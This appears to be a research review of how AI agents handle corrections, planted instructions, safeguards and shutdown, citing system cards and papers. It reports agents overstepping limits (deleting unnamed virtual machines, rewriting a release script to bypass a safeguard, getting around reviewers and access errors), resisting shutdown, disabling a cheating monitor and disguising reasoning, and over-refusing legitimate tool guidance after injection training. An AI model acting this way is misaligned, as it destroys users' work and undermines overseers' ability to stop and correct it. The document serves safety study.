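An instruction in a tool result therefore counts only if the model can follow it without breaking a higher-ranked instruction. This is a problem for corrections, which are usually meant to change an earlier instruction. Suppose a user tells the model to send a report today, and a note in a tool result says "Hold until Monday." The model can't do both, so it should ignore the note and send the report. If the user had typed the same words into the chat, they would have had the same rank as her first instruction, and the model should have followed them because they came later.

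Some developers would give tool results even less influence. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out a five-level hierarchy in which tool results have no authority to give instructions.

Guo and colleagues train a model to put higher-ranking instructions ahead of lower-ranking ones. They give it a simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only in a certain format. A second model then writes a lower-ranking message designed to make it disobey, testing several versions on the first model as it currently stands. A short program checks whether the first model followed the original instruction, and the result determines its reward. This training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions from 0.44 to 1.00, and on a public test from 0.88 to 0.91.

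A model trained only on hostile messages can learn to refuse anything that resembles one. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted refusing them as a failure. When they left these requests out, the average score on harmless requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and a separate helpfulness score fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

A model can also extend its distrust to a channel that was absent from training. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), a small model trained without any tool messages became about five points better at handling conflicts that involved tools.

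*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training against prompt injection makes models disregard legitimate guidance. In one example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and changes the password. After the training, the model stops at the verification step and asks the user for the code. Dhouib and colleagues attribute this to training that constantly pushes the model away from instructions in tool results and seldom rewards it for following legitimate ones.

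The paper's own method, RAISED, gives the model practice in both following guidance from tools and resisting attacks. The model first invents tasks and solves them, and many of these tasks require it to follow guidance from a tool. It then writes attacks to plant in the tool results. A copy of the model learns to respond when the attacks are present as the original did without them. The table shows how Gemma-4-12B did on AgentDyn, a test in which tool results may contain legitimate instructions as well as attacks. SecAlign++ is an earlier training defence.

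| Training | Tasks completed when there is no attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 1.0% |
| RAISED | 60.0% | 1.6% |

RAISED blocked nearly as many attacks as SecAlign++ and kept almost all of the model's ability to complete tasks. The damage from SecAlign++ was fairly specific. After SecAlign++ training, Gemma did about as well as before or better on five other tests of ordinary tool use, and a second model, Nemotron, lost only 2.8 points on AgentDyn.

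Other defences do broader damage. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that the share of valid first actions fell from about 97% to between 23% and 54% after defence training. The models hadn't seen any tool results at that point, so distrust of tools can't explain the drop.

Agents need to follow some instructions in tool results and ignore others. Mavali and colleagues tested this with 89 tasks. They moved necessary information from the user's request into a file or a command's output and put an irrelevant instruction next to it. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 77% of the tasks it could do in their original form, counting only those where it saw the moved information, and it ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions it saw. GPT-5.5 completed 85% but ignored only 27%. Filtering the tool results didn't solve the problem. With GPT-5.4 mini, one filter cut the share of irrelevant instructions carried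 out from 65% to 3%, but it also removed the useful information, and task completion fell from 36% to 1%.

In a database repair task, Claude Opus 4.7 used the information about the damage but dismissed an instruction to save the system's version number because it was "not from the user". This is a sensible rule against planted instructions, but it would also lead the agent to dismiss a note the user had left in the file, unless the agent had another way to find out who wrote it.

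## Do agents obey users who interrupt or edit their work?

Coding agents have become better at keeping users' edits to shared files, probably in part because they practiced with simulated users. They still sometimes mistake a user's work for their own or delete things without being asked. When an agent keeps working after an order to stop, the cause may also be the software around the model, which can delay or lose the order.

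### Why an agent might undo a user's edit

Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a function that reads dates. After the agent reads the file and starts planning, the user renames the function in that file. She doesn't tell the agent, so it can learn of the change only by looking at the file again.

Her edit can now disappear in two ways. The agent may overwrite the whole file with a copy based on the old version, erasing a change it never saw. Or it may see the new name, treat it as a mistake and restore the old one.

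Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across user edits during a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the company's account of that model's risks and tests. Destructive actions include deleting files and running commands that discard recent changes, and even an ordinary instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to one.

OpenAI doesn't explain why Codex tends to undo users' edits. One likely reason is that coding agents do much of their reinforcement learning alone in a workspace, where an unexpected change is probably the agent's own mistake. Restoring the old version is sensible there, and does harm only when someone else is editing the files. If that is right, Codex is a good real-world example of an agent mishandling a kind of correction that was missing from its training. Undoing a correction is also worse than ignoring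 it, because the user's edit is lost.

By default, Codex runs inside a sandbox, software that restricts its file edits to the user's current workspace. This protects the rest of the computer but not the user's own edits, which are in the workspace too.

### Practice with a simulated user

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had a second model play the user and make conflicting edits while Codex worked. Codex earned a reward if it didn't revert those edits before the rollout ended.

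A small example shows why training might need this extra reward. Suppose an agent earns 1 point when its code passes the tests. It passes 70% of the time if it reverts a conflicting edit, and 50% of the time if it works around the edit. Reverting then earns 0.7 points on average and keeping the edit earns 0.5, so training favours reverting. A bonus of 0.3 for keeping the edit raises the second figure to 0.8 and reverses the preference. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI doesn't give the size of its rewards.)

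OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training and test for the next Codex model. For the model after that, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same training plus new instructions in the Codex command-line program, meant to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the test, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a score for one more model.

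| Model | Score for avoiding destructive actions | Relevant change that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | Practice with conflicting edits |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | The same practice |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | The same practice, plus new instructions |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | Practice at undoing only its own changes |
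| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | Practice at undoing only its own changes |

The rising scores are weak evidence that practice with conflicting edits caused the improvement. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI mentions this practice, scored five points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. But GPT-5.1-Codex had already scored four points higher than its own predecessor.

The models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses an updated version of OpenAI's underlying reasoning model, and it was the first model OpenAI trained to continue a task after compaction, when the software shortens the model's record of the task. Either change could have made it more careful with files or better at keeping track of them.

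Chance could also matter, since OpenAI doesn't say how many runs each score is based on. With 200 runs per model, the difference between 0.70 and 0.75 would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a five-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs per model, the standard error would be about two points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came when OpenAI introduced the new instructions. OpenAI later disclosed in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it had tested and released earlier models with extra prompts designed to stop them from overwriting users' work. Some of the jump may therefore come from the prompts rather than from training.

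The cards compare finished models. A controlled comparison would need two copies of one model that differ only in whether a simulated user edited their files during training, and would need to test both copies with and without the cautious prompt.

Another flaw in the reward is that it favours leaving the user's edits alone, even when they should be removed. If a user accidentally saves a half-finished line and then asks for it to be removed, an agent trained only to keep edits might hesitate.

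### Undoing only its own changes

In a harder test, the agent must clean up after a long task in a workspace where the user or another agent has also made changes. It has to undo its own changes and keep everyone else's, so it can't pass by leaving all the files alone.

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
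| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than its predecessor on this test, although it had done much better on the original one. It had practised leaving a user's edits alone while it worked, and it had the new instructions, but neither seems to have taught it to tell the user's changes from its own afterwards.

OpenAI then trained its agents directly on this task, using simulated user work that the agents had to protect without being told to. In GPT-5.4, the score for preserving user work rose from 0.08 to 0.53, while the score on the original test fell from 0.88 to 0.86. If GPT-5.4 were just more capable or more careful, we might expect both scores to rise. These results are the best evidence in the Codex series that practice matters, and they suggest the benefit is fairly specific to what the agent practised. They aren't conclusive, because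 the original test left less room for improvement and GPT-5.4 is a general model, not a Codex one.

GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4 in a different way, apparently by removing its own changes more reliably. OpenAI doesn't define perfect reversion, but it presumably requires the agent to remove all of its own changes without harming the user's. If so, GPT-5.4 fully removed its changes in about a third of the runs where it preserved the user's work, and GPT-5.5 did so in about nine out of ten.

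GPT-5.5 looks less impressive in more realistic work. OpenAI took the beginnings of coding sessions recorded inside the company, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each continue them with simulated tools, and used another model to look for misbehaviour. Some kinds of misbehaviour were significantly more common in GPT-5.5, including treating existing work as its own, ignoring the user's limits on which code to change, and acting when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of the overall increase was in minor misbehaviour.

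The newer model scored higher on a test of telling its own work from the user's, but confused the two more often in ordinary sessions. Those sessions may involve kinds of ownership that the training didn't cover. In a long project, for example, the existing code may include work that the agent wrote in an earlier session and the user has since approved.

### Keeping edits without giving up on the task

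An agent can avoid overwriting a user's edits by doing nothing, so for GPT-5.6 OpenAI added a score that requires the agent to both keep the edits and complete its task correctly. OpenAI also trained the new models to keep users' edits without the extra cautious prompts. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, of which Sol is the largest and Luna the smallest.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
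|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol overwrote edits more often than GPT-5.5 did but was equally likely to finish the task without overwriting anything. These scores imply that GPT-5.5 completed the task in 50% of the runs where it kept the edits, and Sol in 53%. Part of the problem seems to be ability, because the smaller models did worse on both scores and working around someone else's changes is harder than working alone.

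OpenAI doesn't say whether it used the cautious prompt when it retested GPT-5.5 for this comparison, so we can't conclude that training had replaced the prompt, with a score five points lower. GPT-5.5's score here also differs slightly from the 0.90 in its own card, and OpenAI warns that such figures can vary between versions of a model.

When OpenAI replayed internal sessions with Sol, it found more serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.5, although the rate was still low. Sol tended to assume it could do anything the user hadn't clearly forbidden. OpenAI suspects greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is partly responsible, and it saw stronger effects when the model was prompted to keep going.

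In one case, a user gave Sol permission to delete three virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a server. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, ended the programs running on them and removed working files. It later admitted that unsaved work on one of those machines might be gone, and it stopped when the user objected.

Sol obeyed the correction, but by then the damage may have been permanent. The model needed to ask before using machines other than the ones the user had named. Practice at accepting objections wouldn't have helped much.

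Some deletions are bugs rather than ignored corrections. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox. It tried to change $HOME, a setting that normally holds the location of the user's personal folder, and accidentally deleted the whole folder. Nobody had told the model to stop. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake" and responded by steering users towards safer permission settings. A sandbox would also help in these cases.

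### When software tells the agent no

Users often let software do some of the work of correcting an agent. Codex's Auto-review feature, for example, uses a second model to check certain risky commands. If Auto-review blocks a command, it tells the agent so and instructs it not to try anything similar.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that begins just after such a refusal. The agent can give up or look for a safer method, but it fails if it retries a similar command or finds a way around the reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship model, never failed.

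A related test uses barriers in the agent's environment, such as "access denied" errors. Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Both models may have done so much worse on this test because the reviewer's message explicitly orders the agent not to try similar actions, while an error message usually leaves that to the agent's judgement.

OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have practised on them. Its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the effect seems to have carried over to new situations. If so, practice on a wide range of restrictions may transfer better than practice on one kind of file edit did for GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI changed much else between Sol and Astra, including the pretraining data mix, so the tests can't show how much those penalties contributed.

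In simulated office work, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI gave the models a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to zero for Sol and both smaller GPT-5.6 models. A clear instruction can therefore prevent at least some mistakes as effectively as a new model can.

Astra may have done well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks and found serious misbehaviour in 34 of them with Astra and 73 with Sol. The possibility of a test came up in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better on the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, though a model can recognise signs of a test without mentioning them.

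In one of the remaining failures, obeying the user conflicted with respecting a restriction. A user asked Astra to release emergency changes directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception and tried again. It did what the user asked, but a careful colleague would have checked whether this user had the authority to suspend the safeguard.

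### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Interruptions can go wrong even when the model tries to comply. Wu and colleagues interrupted models partway through their reasoning and found two failures besides the self-doubt that can follow an update. One is reasoning leakage, in which a model told to answer immediately continues its reasoning inside the answer. The other is panic, in which a model told to hurry abandons its reasoning and gives a wrong answer.

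Reasoning leakage follows the wording of the order but not its purpose, because the user still has to wait. Panic is closer to overreaction. Someone who asks a model to hurry will usually accept a less thorough answer, but probably not a wrong answer that a little more thought would have prevented.

New information hurt performance most when it arrived near the end of the model's reasoning, with drops of up to 60%. By then the model has written a lot of text supporting the old answer, and it may copy from that text much as the models in the video experiments copied their earlier replies. Wu and colleagues tested existing models from 2025 or earlier, so their results don't show whether training models with interruptions would help.

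Agents that act on websites face a further difficulty, because the effects of their actions remain when a user changes a request. InterruptBench, the benchmark from *When Users Change Their Mind*, tests six models on both success and efficiency after such a change. Efficiency matters because an agent can follow a revised request by starting over.

Suppose a user asks an agent to order a lamp and two bulbs, then says to forget the bulbs. If the bulbs are already in the basket, the agent can't just stop working on them. It must take them out and leave the lamp in. Codex needed the same skill to clean up a shared workspace.

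### Orders that never reach the model

In February 2026, Summer Yue sent an OpenClaw agent messages ordering it to stop deleting her email. Whether the agent ignored them depends on what the software did with them.

An agent's model reads the record of its task only between tool calls, so an order to stop can affect its behaviour only after the software adds it to that record. If the software holds new messages until the task is over, the agent will carry out any remaining deletions, however obedient the model is.

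Developers have to build a way to deliver messages while a model is working. OpenAI's developer documentation lists "mid-turn steering" as a new feature of GPT-6. This feature lets a user send a correction or a changed requirement during the model's work, over a connection that stays open in both directions. OpenAI had already told users in February 2026 that they could steer GPT-5.3-Codex during a task without losing context. An application that doesn't use such a feature may leave a correction waiting.

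Compaction causes a different problem, in which the agent receives an order but loses it when the record of the session is shortened. Yue blamed compaction for the loss of her original instruction to wait for approval. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to work coherently through compaction over millions of tokens, which may help a model keep important information. A simpler safeguard would be for the software to copy the user's standing restrictions into every shortened record, so that keeping them doesn't depend on the model's summary.

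To find out which failure occurred, an investigator would need a log of what the model received before each action. If "STOP OPENCLAW" was in the log and the model's next action was another deletion, the model disregarded the order. If the message wasn't in the log, more training on stop orders would have made no difference. The public screenshot shows when Yue sent her messages, but not when the model received them.

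The same problem can arise when an agent asks a question and nobody answers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI reports that Astra often asked the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows it had recognised the messages as automated.

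Agents should disregard some orders to stop, because attackers can plant them in web pages and files. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max against attacks that included planted attempts to end the task, and the model ignored every attack. An agent may therefore also ignore a user who types "stop" into a file it is reading.

A control that ends the program avoids most of these problems because it works regardless of what the model has learned. However, it can leave a task half done, and it helps only if the user can reach it in time.

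## Can models be trained to accept shutdown and changes to their goals?

Some training makes models less likely to avoid shutdown, but the experiments so far are small and artificial. Training that handles interruptions carelessly can even teach an agent to prevent them.

A factual correction, such as telling an agent that a date is in the wrong format, helps the agent finish its task and earn its reward. But an agent that obeys an order to stop may lose the whole reward. Similarly, an agent that accepts a new goal will probably achieve less of its old one.

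Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction from outside. Such an agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents. A simple program can't resist being turned off, so corrigibility becomes a problem only for agents capable enough to consider disabling their off switch or talking people out of using it.

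### How practice can backfire

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone stops it, which happens half the time. It can disable the stop switch, but it loses 1 point for doing so. The agent averages 5 points if it leaves the switch alone and 9 if it disables it, so reinforcement learning will favour disabling it.

Suppose nobody interrupts the agent during training. Leaving the switch alone earns 10 points and disabling it earns 9, so the agent has no reason to disable it. But it has never received a stop order, so it hasn't learned to stop when told to.

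Rewarding the agent for stopping works only if the reward is the right size. If obeying a stop order earns 4 points, leaving the switch alone earns 7 on average, and disabling it earns more. If obeying earns 14, the agent does better when someone stops it than when it finishes, so it has a reason to provoke an interruption. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They point out that an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers will press it.

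In this example, any shutdown reward between 8 and 10 points avoids both problems. But a reward of 9 would fail badly on a task worth 100 points, because the agent would earn 99 by disabling the switch and only 54.5 on average by leaving it alone. The reward therefore has to match what the agent could otherwise have earned, which is hard to know in a complicated task.

Penalties for disabling the switch have a similar weakness. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent with a reason to avoid correction will look for methods the penalties don't cover. They wanted an agent with no such reason, but didn't find a design that met all their requirements.

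### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong looked for ways to interrupt an agent during training without affecting what it learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out for a box to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

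"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's actions, not as an event in the world. During an interruption, the agent follows a fixed routine, such as standing still. A learning method is "safely interruptible" if, despite the interruptions, the agent eventually behaves in the way that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

Whether a method has this property depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move their estimates towards different targets:

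Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that continuing is worth 10, standing still is worth 0, and interruptions force the agent to stand still half the time. Ignoring γ, Q-learning always uses 10, the value of the best available action. Sarsa uses 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. So only Sarsa learns that disabling the switch is worth a point.

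Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent's world has a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and the agent keeps trying every action in each of them. Interruptions must sometimes fail during learning, or they could stop the agent from exploring enough, but their success rate can rise towards 100%. Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, although a simple modification makes it so. They also prove that an idealised agent that no real computer could run can be made safely interruptible in deterministic worlds.

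Sarsa learns about the behaviour it is following, while Q-learning can learn about a better one. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) finds that this distinction doesn't reliably predict how algorithms adapt. One version of Sarsa, for example, eventually behaves just like Q-learning.

These proofs offer limited reassurance about language models. Reinforcement learning for language models usually scores whole rollouts, so an interruption that reduces reward affects what the model learns. And in Orseau and Armstrong's setting, the interruption controls the agent directly, so the agent never learns to obey an order, even though it learns no reason to avoid interruptions.

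### What current models do when told to stop

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether thirteen models would resist being shut down. Thorstad describes the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The models worked through a series of mathematics problems until a notice warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

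At that point nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the user told them to, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the user stated that the order applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the user stated that it took priority over every other instruction.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model complied at once in 84% of runs when its instructions mentioned shutdown, and in all 1,000 runs when they also said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. With the original, less clear instructions, it also complied every time if the shutdown order came after it had submitted its answers. These results are more consistent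 with a conflict between two instructions than with a wish to survive.

Gemini may also have treated the exercise as a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it had been told about shutdown and didn't comply at once, its reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) made the setting more realistic. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted an order to stop, and recorded the tested model's next response. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, one for each combination of seven models, 150 tasks, six kinds of order and ten positions in the recording.

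The tasks came from real sessions in SWE-chat and two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (working at a command line). Biyani and colleagues also ran the benchmark tests without the signature check, and planted false stop orders in files and query results that the agent would read. The table shows how often each model failed to stop when it should have, and how many planted orders it obeyed.

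| Model | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | SWE-chat, with check | Planted orders obeyed, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 6.1% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
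| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 0% | 1 of 32 |

On SWE-bench, no model failed more than 3.6% of the time with the check. Without it, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 16.0% of the time and Kimi K3 failed 11.0% of the time.

Without a way to check an order's signature, Gemini usually obeyed real orders but also obeyed most of the false ones. Fable 5 and Qwen had the opposite problem. Once Fable 5 could check the signature, it stopped every time on Terminal-Bench, so it had probably failed earlier because it was unsure who had sent the order. The version with the check also listed stopping as an option, which may have helped. Qwen often called the order suspicious but rarely used the check.

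Doubt about the order can't explain every failure, because 61% of the failures in SWE-chat came after the model had verified it. Some of the failures are less serious than they sound. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures labeled by stated reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the response that meant postponing.

The test records only the next response, so it can't detect an agent that tries to stop people from giving the order. It also doesn't cover goals that a model might have acquired in training, since all the tasks came from the prompt.

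### Does training on tasks cause the resistance?

According to ScienceAlert, the Palisade researchers suspect that the models have a drive to complete tasks rather than a will to survive. Reinforcement learning that rewards agents only for finishing may be one source of this drive. This is still a hypothesis, and most of the evidence concerns the conflict between a task and a stop order, not the models' earlier training.

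The evidence for the conflict is fairly good. Gemini's resistance disappeared when it had already finished its task. In *ShutdownMod*, agents failed least often on all three datasets when the order told them that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use their changes, which removes the reason to finish. When agents were warned that the budget was nearly gone and ordered to stop, they sometimes hurried instead. Kimi wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

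The Google DeepMind team concluded that the model had avoided shutdown because its instructions were ambiguous. A reader replied to their post that the model may well have recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it finish its task, but given more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, clearer instructions hide the tendency without removing it, and more training on long tasks could strengthen it. Both explanations fit the results, because the experiment changed the instructions but not the training.

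*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, but it concerns changing course after failures, not obeying orders to stop. Small language models learned a puzzle game from records of an ideal player. When those records rarely showed the player switching to a different approach, reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. Whether training made an agent more likely to persist with a failing approach depended on how often the right action succeeded beforehand and how much experience the agent had of it succeeding.

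By analogy, a model that rarely stops when told to, or is never rewarded for stopping, may become even less likely to stop. A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same tasks. The first would receive no stop orders, the second would receive them but get no reward for obeying, and the third would get the same reward for obeying as for finishing the task. If task training causes the resistance, the first copy should obey less often than the original model did. If practice at stopping helps, the third should obey more often than the first, including on tasks unlike those in training.

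### Would an agent resist because shutdown is new to it?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar give a mathematical reason to expect trouble when training never included shutdown. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or move to other unfamiliar situations. Training determined the rewards it pursues in familiar situations, but not in these new ones.

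Suppose an agent has learned a reward of 5 for shutting down and 2 for a situation it can revisit indefinitely, and shutting down is its best choice. If the two numbers are swapped, the agent can collect 5 repeatedly by staying on, so it will avoid shutdown if it gives enough weight to future rewards. Every set of rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours staying on. With nine such situations, there are nine counterparts, so if all these sets of rewards are equally likely, the chance that the agent shuts down is at most one in ten.

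Thorstad objects to the assumption that they are equally likely. Models learn general features of situations, so an agent that has learned not to steal one kind of snake probably won't steal another. It might similarly infer from its other training that it should honour a shutdown request. The low failure rates in *ShutdownMod* fit Thorstad's view better than the assumption of equal likelihood, although the developers may have trained those models on stop orders.

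He also criticises a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under the theorem, an agent that meets certain conditions will try to prevent shutdown whenever it prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to run. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that a dog may want to eat something from the ground but still drop it when told to. A person's request can be a sign that continuing is dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will care whether it ignores them.

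This is a good objection to treating resistance as almost inevitable. It leaves open whether a particular agent has learned to care about such requests, and agents that continue after verifying an order evidently don't always give them enough weight. Thorstad mainly disputes a stronger claim, that it would be difficult to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe. The Palisade experiment is weak evidence for that claim because it involved mathematics problems and no serious harm, and because clearer instructions removed most of the resistance. Thorstad does accept that current training may include too few shutdown requests.

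### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to change an agent's reward so that it accepts both shutdown and new goals. The method first gives the agent a free way to refuse updates, which makes it pointless to spend effort preventing them. It then rewards each action immediately, according to what the action would be worth if the agent refused every update. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting:

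new reward = (value of the action if the agent refuses updates) + (δ if it accepts)

In the earlier example, carrying on while refusing any stop order is worth 10, and disabling the switch first is worth 9. If δ is 0.1, accepting stop orders raises these values to 10.1 and 9.1. The agent should therefore leave the switch alone and stop if told to. It receives its reward before anyone can interrupt, so a stop order doesn't reduce that reward.

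Hudson proves that this works for almost any goal that doesn't value its own preservation, with no loss of performance when nobody requests an update. An extension covers agents that the first agent creates. But the proof assumes that the agent can predict the value of each action if it refused updates. The method also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates in ways that don't hinder its goal, so engineers have to ensure that every way of blocking them hinders the goal at least slightly.

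Hudson trained agents in two gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of square tiles. In the first, the agent should accept shutdown through an official channel but may disable an unofficial one. The transformed reward usually produced this behaviour, while ordinary training, bonuses for accepting shutdown and a built-in rule to accept official orders almost never did. In the second, the agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision could trigger a change to its goal. A large bonus for accepting changes worked nearly as well as the transformed reward, but agents trained with the bonus often passed up ripe fruit next to them to seek out the supervised fruit that would trigger a goal change. Soares and colleagues had predicted this kind of behaviour when the reward for accepting correction is too high.

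The language-model test used prompts without fine-tuning. Three models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, along with a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When Hudson described their goal in the transformed form, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%.

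The models still cheated about 92% of the time. This was expected, because the transformation keeps the original goal and changes only how the agent responds to correction. The test did not include a plain order to accept shutdown, which might have worked just as well, given the results with Gemini. Hudson expects training to instil the behaviour more robustly than prompts do, but this has not been tested.

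### Training models not to care how long they run

A different proposal trains agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), first tried it on simple gridworld agents. The agent collects coins, and it can press a button that gives it more time. It faces the same situation repeatedly, without remembering its earlier choices, and earns less if it keeps choosing the same length of run:

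reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected / most coins available in a run of that length)

Here i is the number of the attempt, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent collects every available coin on its third attempt. It earns 0.9 if it chose the same length both times before, and about 1.11 if it chose the other length both times. Because it can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

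In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to neural networks in gridworlds that weren't used in training. Conventionally trained agents nearly always chose the same length in a given gridworld, while the new agents varied their choice. The new agents also collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the conventional agents. This may be because randomness kept the new agents from memorising the training gridworlds.

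They also fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, one with each kind of reward, and gave each copy the option of a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer, which would reduce human oversight. The conventionally trained copy took this option in 91% of cases and the other copy in 47%. The controlled comparison is useful, but choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so the second copy may have learned only to do that.

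A newer version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts about short and long runs. It then uses a better test, in which the models can spend effort to make a later shutdown more likely. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which gives a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, which gives 9. The average is 6.0. If the model spends effort on changing the odds to 30% and 70%, the scores fall to 3 and 8, but the average rises to 6.5. A model that simply maximises its average score should therefore spend the effort, while a model that is neutral about when it shuts down should refuse, because the effort lowers its score whether the shutdown comes early or late.

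| Model | Average probability of paying, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 23% |

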